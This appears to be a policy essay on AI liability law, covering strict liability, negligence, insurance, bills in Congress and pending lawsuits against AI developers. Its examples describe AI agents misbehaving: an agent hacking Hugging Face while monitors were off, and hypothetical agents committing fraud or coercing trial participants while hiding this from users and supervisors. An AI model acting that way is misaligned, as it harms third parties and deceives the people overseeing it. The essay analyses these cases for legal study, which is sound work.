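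In 2023 Jonathon Penney and Bruce Schneier warned that microdirectives could come with constant surveillance, since a system has to know what people are doing to instruct them. That objection is weaker for a frontier developer than for a driver, because a company has less claim to privacy than a person does and many proposals would already give inspectors wide access to developers' records. Security is a greater worry, because a government system holding every developer's test results and release plans would be an attractive target for theft.

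The idea looks more practical for companies that deploy AI in common ways. Thousands of employers use similar hiring tools, so a regulator could collect enough records to compare the results of different precautions, and a mistake in one instruction would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These are also the companies for which an ordinary precise rule is already most likely to be worth its cost.

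## How liability leaves precautions to the firm

Liability avoids the cost of writing detailed instructions, because each developer works out for itself which precautions are worth taking.

### The developer's calculation

A developer that has to pay for the harm its models cause can treat future damages as a business cost, which it estimates by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability. It then has a financial reason to adopt any precaution that costs less than it is likely to save in damages.

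Suppose a developer's agents have a 3% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. A new monitoring system would cost $4 million a year and reduce that chance to 1%. The expected saving is:

(3% − 1%) × $500 million = $10 million

The developer gains $6 million a year on average, so it installs the system. If its engineers find another precaution that works equally well for $2 million, it will use that one instead, and no official needs to know about either. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) mentions several options a developer could compare, including changing a system's architecture, spending more on alignment research and using a model internally for longer before releasing it. A regulator would struggle to compare these without the developer's data.

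The incentive weakens if the developer can't pay for all the harm. A company with only $100 million loses the same amount whether it causes $100 million of harm or $500 million. Monitoring then saves it only 2% of $100 million, or $2 million, so it won't spend $4 million on the system. Monitoring would be worth buying only if the company had more than $200 million.

A rich company may also skip the system if it doesn't expect victims to identify it. If they can identify the responsible developer only a third of the time, the expected saving falls to about $3.3 million.

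The calculation also depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer that thinks the chance of harm is 0.3%, and that monitoring would reduce it to 0.1%, expects to save just $1 million, so it won't buy the system however much money it has.

### What a court has to name

Under negligence, a victim normally has to show that the developer failed to take a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. The court judges that precaution, usually by relying on industry customs and expert witnesses. Under strict liability, the victim still has to prove that the developer's model caused the harm, but nobody has to say what the developer should have done differently.

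This difference affects which precautions developers take. Suppose only the developer's engineers know that the $4 million monitoring system would work. A court deciding a negligence case might never hear about it, so the developer could leave it out and pay nothing after an accident. Under strict liability, the developer would install it and would also have a reason to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet.

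Weil expects courts in negligence cases to ask whether a developer used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all, given how little anyone knew about making it safe. He compares this to a case in which an SUV hits a pedestrian. A court would ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car.

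If he is right, negligence law would currently require little from AI developers beyond practices such as access control and logging, because few other practices are settled.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe American product liability law as a mix of strict and negligence-like rules that varies by state. Many states, for example, expect a victim who claims that a design was defective to describe a safer alternative, so the court still has to consider a particular precaution. It is unclear whether courts will treat AI models as products.

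Some proposals would help victims who can't identify a missing precaution. One is Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design. It would cover a case in which a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities through fraudulent emails and hides this from the user. Under current law, the victims might have to prove that the developer left out a specific safeguard, which may be impossible. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would have been a tort (a civil wrong) if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

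Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence but suggests letting a jury find the developer negligent from the model's behaviour alone if the model has clearly malfunctioned. The developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care, whereas the Rhode Island bill would make it pay even if it had.

### Whether liability should come first

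Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from the fact that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. Economists often recommend taxing such activities. A tax suits carbon dioxide because officials can measure emissions and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, Weil thinks officials can't easily measure how much risk a training run creates, but a victim will often be able to trace harm to a particular system. He therefore wants developers to pay for harm after it occurs.

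Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that liability avoids "the need to prescribe specific mitigations before best practices emerge". Courts decide after the harm, when they know more, and developers pay according to how much harm they did. Weil and Arnold add that liability requires less political agreement than detailed regulation. Someone who thinks AI is nearly harmless can accept a law that charges developers only for actual harm.

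Van der Merwe and colleagues give liability an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They think it could serve as a stopgap until governments regulate frontier AI and support the regulations afterwards, but they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. They point out that a lawsuit can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first, so courts may be slow to tell developers what the law requires. Judges and juries may also lack technical expertise, and many of the experts who could help them have close ties to AI companies.

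Proving causation is another problem. If a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum also doubt that liability is suited to systems with so many uses, because monitoring and enforcement are difficult.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry about something like the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimates what the item is worth. The developer that releases models most eagerly may be the one that most underestimates their danger. This seems a serious weakness in the argument that liability can work without agreement about risk, since that argument relies on each company acting on its own estimate.

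Weil would require developers of potentially dangerous models to buy liability insurance, with higher requirements for more capable models. A developer could deploy such a model only if it found affordable insurance or raised enough money to cover the risk itself. Weil admits that this is partly regulation.

Insurance would change the calculation for the developer that thinks its risk is 0.3%. An insurer that puts the risk at 3% would need to charge at least $15 million a year to cover the full $500 million. If monitoring reduced the risk to 1%, the minimum would fall to $5 million. The developer would then buy the $4 million system to save $10 million in premiums, even if it thought the insurer's estimate was too high.

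This depends on finding an insurer that can estimate the risk and is willing to cover all of it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers typically want to limit what they might have to pay, and may find catastrophic AI risks impossible to insure. Insurers could also set their own safety requirements, though some researchers think people exaggerate how much insurers influence their customers.

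Weil agrees that courts might develop the law too slowly, and wants legislatures to establish strict liability in advance. He also argues that courts would face fewer difficult technical questions under strict liability than under negligence. Regulators have to estimate risks too, and must do so before they know how a system will fail.

### The benefits that developers don't receive

Both sides agree that AI can benefit people who never pay the developer. Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence over strict liability is that courts can consider these benefits when deciding whether a developer acted reasonably.

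For example, suppose a developer could earn $20 million from a tool that helps companies find weaknesses in their own software. The tool would create another $50 million of benefits for the public, but even with reasonable care it would cause $30 million of harm. Society would gain $40 million overall. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm and would lose $10 million, so it wouldn't release the tool. Under negligence, it could take reasonable care, release the tool and keep the $20 million.

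Weil thinks governments should reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers avoid paying for harm. A subsidy of more than $10 million would make the tool profitable even under strict liability. But officials would have to estimate the public benefits of many models, which may be no easier than choosing their safeguards.

Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence because it covers more situations than specialised forms of liability such as product liability. A developer can cause harm by using a model internally or failing to protect it from theft, even if it never sells the model. The Hugging Face attack, for example, mostly involved an unreleased research model.

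### Harms too large to pay for

Liability is weakest against the largest disasters because no company could pay for them. Weil proposes charging developers extra for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It tricks and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors, and 100 participants then suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages would be $10 million. But suppose the jury also decides that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is:

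0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Weil would add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant. A developer that expected to pay this much would have a reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe as well as the risk to participants.

American courts would currently be reluctant to do this. They usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary award. Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. He acknowledges both obstacles but thinks state courts could relax the recklessness requirement and legislatures could change the law.

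Punitive damages would also depend heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. An estimate of 0.02% instead of 0.2% would reduce them from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil agrees that the estimate is difficult, but notes that regulators need similar estimates to decide how strict to be, and that a jury at least has evidence of how the system failed.

Even a correct estimate gives the right incentive only if a smaller accident is likely. If the system in Weil's example had only a one in ten chance of causing an accident that led to a lawsuit, the developer would expect, before using it, to pay $200 million in punitive damages for creating a $2 billion risk. A court could make up the difference by awarding $20 billion, but the developer might not be able to pay it.

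Weil concedes that his approach would work poorly if catastrophes were unlikely to be preceded by "warning shots", meaning smaller accidents that reveal the danger. The Hugging Face attack suggests that out-of-control agents will produce some. It is much less reassuring about biological weapons, because the first serious attack with one might be a catastrophe. Even after a warning shot, somebody who has suffered a loss has to sue. Hugging Face, for example, could settle any claim privately.

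Precautions against small accidents may also do little to prevent large ones. A filter might stop an agent from sending fraudulent emails without reducing the chance that the agent helps somebody make a weapon. Weil doesn't think this is especially likely, but accepts that it might justify other policies.

Lawmakers can also deal with huge losses by limiting what companies must pay. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress capped the liability of nuclear power companies and required them to buy insurance up to the cap. Weil opposes this model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers need a strong reason to find out. A $100 million cap would affect the monitoring decision described earlier in the same way as if the firm had only $100 million to pay.

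### Research that helps every developer

Strict liability encourages a developer to pay for safety research that reduces its own damages, but does much less to encourage research that helps everybody. Weil (2024) explains in *The limits of liability* that safety research is a public good, because one company can use an idea without using it up, and it is hard to use an idea without others learning it.

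Suppose a research project costs $30 million and would save each of five developers $10 million in damages. Together they would save $50 million, but none would pay for the project alone. They could share the cost, but each would be better off if the other four paid. Weil recommends prizes and other public subsidies for such research, along with continued private philanthropy.

Weil identifies other problems that liability can't solve alone. People are unlikely to win damages for the effect of AI misinformation on an election. Developers might move to countries with weaker liability laws, and courts may struggle to collect from a foreign company with few local assets. Governments often can't be sued, and officials who use AI respond more to politics than to damages.

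### Whether developers would stop looking for risks

A developer that investigates its models creates documents that a victim could use in court. Ramakrishnan therefore expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks.

To see how this might happen, suppose the developer in the earlier monitoring example doesn't yet know that its agents are dangerous, but a $1 million study would reveal the problem. If it does the study and ignores the result, a victim has a 90% chance of proving negligence. If it never does the study, or does it and installs the $4 million monitoring system, the chance is 20%. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars per year.

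| Developer's choice | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under negligence | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do no study | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Do the study and ignore it | 16 | 14.5 | 16 |
| Do the study and install monitoring | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Society is best off if the developer does the study and installs monitoring, but under negligence the developer saves $3 million by not doing the study. That incentive changes if courts treat the failure to investigate as careless. If a developer that did no study had more than a 40% chance of losing in court, doing the study and installing monitoring would be its cheapest choice.

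Strict liability gives the developer a better reason to investigate, because the developer has to pay whether or not it knew about the danger. But the developer still has a reason to keep the results private, since publishing them could help victims prove that its model caused their losses. If it keeps them private, other developers and the public don't learn about the danger.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, or count doing so as evidence of reasonable care. They also suggested strict liability for certain risks. In a 2026 article, Ramakrishnan argues that no change to the liability rules would be enough. He wants a government body or neutral outside experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce risks properly.

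There is little direct evidence of how strong this effect is. Anthropic searched millions of transcripts for incidents and published what it found, so the risk of a lawsuit doesn't always stop developers from disclosing incidents. But if California's allegations are right, OpenAI did not publish most of its incidents. Fear of lawsuits could explain some of that, as could embarrassment or unfinished investigations.

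At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley called for developers to be liable for their agents, while METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and safeguards (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Several senators supported more public reporting. If Ramakrishnan is right, Hawley's proposal could make companies less willing to report voluntarily, so Congress would need to make reporting compulsory.

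### Proposals in Congress

Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards for an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. A company that knowingly ran an agent could also be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage by hacking. The federal and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop offenders.

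Hawley has described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The bill's standard for developers is closer to negligence than to the strict liability this phrase suggests. A court would have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, and a developer that had them might not have to pay even if its agent did a lot of damage. Hawley also wrote in a newspaper article that companies should be liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion". Recklessness would normally be harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards.

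In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have struggled to deny knowing that its agents might hack, since it was testing how well they could. The dispute would probably have been about its safeguards. OpenAI could have pointed to its tested environment, while prosecutors could have pointed to the monitors that weren't running.

The words "had reason to know" should give developers less reason to avoid tests that might reveal problems, because they could be liable without actual knowledge. The threat of prison, which Murphy emphasised, might also influence executives whose company couldn't pay for a disaster, but it could make them more nervous about writing down what they discovered.

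Graham reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill (*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Congress had not passed it by 9 November, when the law firm Dickinson Wright discussed its possible effects in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

The CLAIM Act is at an earlier stage. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a draft on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that it is intended to help people harmed by AI sue developers for damages.

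Helping third parties sue makes sense because a stranger whose computer an agent attacks can't switch to a safer model or negotiate a contract, as a customer can. The effect on developers' precautions would depend on how a law made lawsuits easier. A law that removed the need to prove carelessness would encourage precautions that courts don't know about. One that helped victims trace an attack would most affect developers that currently expect to escape notice.

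Hawley also introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025 with Democratic Senator Dick Durbin. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reports that the bill would classify AI systems as products. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue developers over a flawed design, a lack of warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous system. Companies that deploy AI could be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill would settle whether AI is a product, which state courts have mostly left open. But because it is based on product liability, it might not help with harm from models that developers use only internally.

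Developers can also try to move the cost of liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Weil and Arnold think companies should generally be free to divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no part in the negotiation. A third party could still sue the provider, but if the contract also made the customer reimburse the provider, the provider would lose much of its reason to take precautions. The customer would want a safer model, but it couldn't retrain the model or monitor its internal calculations. It could only ask the provider to do so, pay more for a safer product or switch providers.

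## How courts set the standard of care when practice is unsettled

However a contract allocates losses, anyone who sues an AI developer for negligence still has to persuade a court that the developer took too little care. The standard of care is the level of precaution that a court treats as reasonable. To set it, courts weigh the burden of precautions against the risks, and consider other firms' practices, published standards, the firm's own documents and expert testimony. This is easier when people broadly agree on how accidents happen and how to prevent them.

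### Comparing cost with risk

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man who should have been aboard had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. He weighed the burden of a precaution (B) against the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). On this approach, a firm is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when:

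B < P × L

If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction. Hand didn't put a figure on any of the three terms. He concluded that the owner should have kept somebody aboard during working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and barges often got knocked about.

The formula is hard to use for AI because experts may disagree widely about the probability of harm. For example, a developer might be able to spend $4 million a year on a precaution against a $500 million harm.

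| Cut in yearly risk, according to the expert | Expected saving per year | Does the formula require the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $0.5 million | No |
| 0.8 percentage points | $4 million | Break-even |
| 5 percentage points | $25 million | Yes |

The victim's expert might estimate 5 points and the developer's 0.1, and neither could offer much proof. An evaluation can show how often a monitor catches bad behaviour in a simulation, but to turn that into a yearly risk, an expert also has to estimate how often agents would misbehave in real use and how much damage would follow.

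This disagreement matters less when a precaution is cheap. If logging costs $50,000 a year, it only has to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points to be worth the money, so an expert who thought it cut the risk by 0.1 points would still have to recommend it. A court could apply the formula confidently to logging and still be unable to reach an answer for an expensive training method.

Judges seldom give juries the formula. They instead ask jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person or firm would have acted. After an accident, almost any missing precaution can look obvious. American courts limit this problem by generally refusing to treat a later repair as proof of earlier carelessness. The monitoring that OpenAI added after the Hugging Face attack therefore wouldn't show that the company was negligent in July, though a victim could still point to the warning signs its staff saw in May.

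### When custom isn't enough

A court can avoid some of the arithmetic by asking what other firms do. But it doesn't have to adopt their practice as the standard of care, as two well-known cases show.

In March 1928 two tugs lost two coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that would have persuaded them to take shelter. The trial judge thought that almost all coastal tugs carried radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found that only some did, but he still held the tugs' owners liable because a radio was cheap and reliable, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

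The eye doctors in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) saw Barbara Helling for about nine years before testing her for glaucoma. By then she was 32 and had lost much of her sight. Eye doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington state's supreme court held the doctors negligent despite this custom, because the pressure test was simple, cheap and harmless.

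The court may have been too confident. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of healthy patients, doctors would investigate about 1,250 healthy people for every one with glaucoma. Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a law intended to restore the ordinary professional standard, and few courts elsewhere have followed the decision.

Hand's reasoning would work well for access control, or for disconnecting a test environment from the internet, because engineers understand these precautions and they cost little compared with a serious attack. *Helling* suggests that courts could go wrong on monitors and evaluations, because a judge may notice how little a test costs to run without asking how many false alarms it produces.

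### Do safety frameworks amount to a custom?

Frontier developers publish frameworks that describe how they test models for dangerous abilities and which safeguards they will adopt in response. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and California's SB 53 has since required large frontier developers to do so. A victim's lawyer could reasonably argue that testing for dangerous abilities before release is now customary.

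A custom is much harder to find in the details. Anthropic assigns safeguards to "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" capability, and Google DeepMind has its own list of critical capabilities. These thresholds differ, so a model could need stronger protection under one framework but not another. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

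Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped it. A victim arguing that a reasonable developer would have paused before training a particular model could cite the pledge as a leading developer's current commitment if training began in January 2026, but not if it began in March. Anthropic could reply that pausing alone does little good when competitors continue. That may be right, but the court would then have to judge the strategy of an entire industry.

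One company's revision matters this much because so few frontier developers exist. Hundreds of tug owners would have struggled to coordinate on not carrying radios, but five AI companies could each relax a safeguard after watching the others. Courts therefore have more reason than usual to treat custom only as evidence of reasonable care.

Technical standards help even less with the details. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describe how an organisation should identify and manage its risks. American courts usually let a jury hear whether a firm followed such a standard, but don't treat this as conclusive. Compliance might show that a developer was well organised without showing that 500 test runs were enough. Statutes can be just as vague. Ramakrishnan notes that, according to the findings behind SB 53, safety will depend partly on developers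 taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Courts would still have to decide how much care that requires.

### Promises, warnings and expert witnesses

A court could also compare a developer's conduct with its own promises. Several developers have made voluntary commitments to governments to guard against dangerous model behaviour. Ramakrishnan argues that these developers should no longer be able to deny a duty to take such care. He admits that this stretches the usual legal principle, because a victim may never have relied on the promise. But governments asked for the commitments partly to protect potential victims, and might have faced more pressure to regulate if developers had not made them.

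State attorneys general use companies' promises more directly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over allegedly unfounded claims that its products were safe. The complaints cite an allegedly unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Texas has brought a similar case under its consumer protection law. OpenAI replied that it had worked closely with experts to reduce risks, and Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that the company consulted more than 170 mental health specialists in late 2025.

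In a case about a broken promise, a judge can compare what the company said with what it did, and may not need to decide how much testing is reasonable. But such cases give developers a reason to promise less, for example by never pledging to pause.

Internal warnings can also be easier for a jury to assess than training methods. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint from a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that an employee restored it the next day. She later reported him, and says OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. If she can prove this, a jury could decide, without knowing how OpenAI trained the model, whether the company was careless.

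For most questions about training, however, a jury would need an expert, and Ramakrishnan expects victims to have trouble finding one. Former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and may still own shares in their former employers. These organisations also need developers' permission to test their models, which gives them a reason not to testify against the developers.

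Even if an expert is willing to testify, the judge may exclude the testimony. Federal judges and many state judges have to check that an expert's method is reliable, and may ask for its error rate. An expert who claims that a monitor cuts the yearly risk by five percentage points probably has no error rate to give. Without this testimony, the victim may have no way to prove carelessness.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest that courts examine the AI system itself and treat its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This would give a court something concrete to inspect, but the court would still need to know what a careful developer would have built.

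### What AI lawsuits have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have defined what reasonable care requires in training a frontier model. The main cases have settled, are still pending or were decided on other grounds.

The closest case was a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described to a journalist as accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, which left the court without a standard to apply. She noted OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users, but didn't specify what such efforts must include.

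*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of defective design. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a platform for creating and talking to chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to her complaint, he had felt he was in love with one of the chatbots (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026). In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains that the product claims survived because they concerned features of the app, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas the chatbot expressed.

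Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. On either reading, the judge assumed Garcia's allegations were true and decided only that the case could continue, not whether the app was defective or the company careless.

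No jury will answer those questions in Garcia's case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four others. The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*), but it was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month. If a judge approves at a hearing on 7 December, it plans to sell its app for $24.7 million in cash and a technology licence to Disney for $20 million (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*).

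Other private suits and several government investigations were still open when the company filed for bankruptcy. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company hopes to resolve all the claims together in that proceeding. That might get some money to victims, but other developers are unlikely to learn from it how much care the law requires.

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where a court has coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI. They include *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in August 2025 after he died by suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the first eight suits rely on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. Those four cite California's ban on deliberately encouraging or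 helping with suicide. The ban gives the court an existing standard to apply, but the families would still have to show that it covers a company for what its chatbot wrote.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate is suing in state court. In April a federal judge let both cases continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If both reach trial, the two juries could disagree about whether ChatGPT's safeguards were adequate.

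Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families are suing OpenAI in Florida. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also denies that ChatGPT is a product (Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026)). By 25 November it had asked the court to dismiss the families' amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026)). If OpenAI wins on duty, the court won't need to consider whether it was careful.

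The nearest example of a jury verdict comes from social media, where a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars. In June the trial judge upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had caused harm regardless of the content it carried (Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Meta expects to win on appeal. The verdict suggests that juries are willing to judge an app's design, but they would probably find it harder to judge how a company trained a model.

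The suits over AI agents may address that question more directly. California's case concerns the Hugging Face attack, and Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's October complaint includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

### Ways to supply a standard

SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. Courts would have judged whether a developer had done so by considering four factors: the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was conclusive. These factors would have helped a court identify the least careful developer, but would have helped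 much less if every developer had done too little.

Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction adapts an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which allows the same inference when, for example, a barrel falls from a warehouse window and hits a pedestrian. He suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide would meet both definitions. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

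Ramakrishnan thinks victims in the worst cases could probably find evidence of carelessness anyway. The main benefit would be that they could sue more cheaply, get larger settlements and manage without an expert.

The inference that a developer was careless is sound only if careful developers' models rarely misbehave in the same way. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and their models commit a certain kind of fraud ten times per million uses. If careful developers' models commit it once per million uses, and all the models get equal use, about 91% of frauds (10 in 11) come from careless developers' models. If the careful developers' rate is eight per million, the share falls to about 56% (10 in 18). Nobody has good estimates of either rate. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk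 that AI agents will harm third parties.

A malfunction rule also wouldn't help a victim if the developer owed them no duty of care. Negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and property damage, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly gets into someone's database. The model damages nothing, but the owner has to pay for an investigation. He would extend the duty of care to such cases by borrowing from computer crime law. Some of Hugging Face's costs may be of this kind.

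Another approach is to treat AI developers like doctors. In most malpractice cases, courts defer to what competent members of the profession do, which is why *Helling* was so unusual. The law professor Bryan Choi examined this customary-care standard in *AI Malpractice* (2024). The standard tolerates a range of practices above a minimum level of competence, so it suits a field whose science is contested. But unlike doctors, AI developers don't need a licence or years of supervised training, and customs at the frontier come from a few competing companies rather than thousands of practitioners. Deferring to those customs would give the companies a lot of control over their own legal duties.

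In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her medication (Field, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, 2026). A court could easily hold that no competent doctor would have given such advice and still not know how OpenAI should have trained the model differently.

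In many states, victims who bring product liability claims are expected to describe a feasible, safer design. They could propose a filter that the developer already uses on another product. Proposing a different training method is much harder, because victims can't train a frontier model to show that the method works, and the developer can argue that the resulting model would be less useful.

California law is more favorable to victims. Since 1978, the state's courts have held that once a victim shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the San Francisco court decides that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI might have to supply the technical evidence that the families lack.

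The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles the product question by counting software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Victims have to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness. In a rule close to Ramakrishnan's idea, courts must presume that a product was defective if an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use caused the damage, unless the manufacturer can rebut this.

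A manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer can't plead ignorance of a problem that researchers have already described in published work. The defence doesn't cover a known defect that nobody can fix. It is well known that people can jailbreak language models, so a developer couldn't use the defence just because nobody knows how to prevent jailbreaks. A court would still have to decide whether a model that people can jailbreak is defective, which depends on how much safety the public is entitled to expect.

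The defence would be more useful against a claim over a new kind of failure, at least until somebody documented that kind of failure. But a developer that still controls its model after release has to keep up with the research, because the relevant knowledge includes discoveries made while it has control. Member states can also withdraw the defence for certain products. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the directive would not have helped a company like Hugging Face.

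### Whether a verdict can freeze a technique

In principle, a verdict is much easier to depart from than a prescriptive rule, because it binds only the parties to the case and the next jury can hear newer evidence. But firms may adopt a precaution because it helps them in court and then be afraid to drop it.

In the 1970s, American hospitals began to monitor babies' heartbeats electronically throughout labour. Trials later found that, compared with checking the heartbeat at intervals, continuous monitoring reduced seizures in newborns but led to more caesareans and didn't clearly reduce deaths or cerebral palsy. Hospitals still use it widely, partly because it is convenient and partly because obstetricians fear having to defend a lawsuit without a recording.

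One of Ramakrishnan's suggestions for legislatures could have a similar effect. A developer would face extra penalties, and its directors could be personally liable, if it caused a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used and that plausibly would have prevented the catastrophe. This would stop a whole industry from lagging behind, as Hand thought the tug owners had. It would also encourage developers to copy every precaution their rivals took, including useless ones. For example, a developer might keep paying to monitor its models' written reasoning long after that reasoning had stopped being informative.

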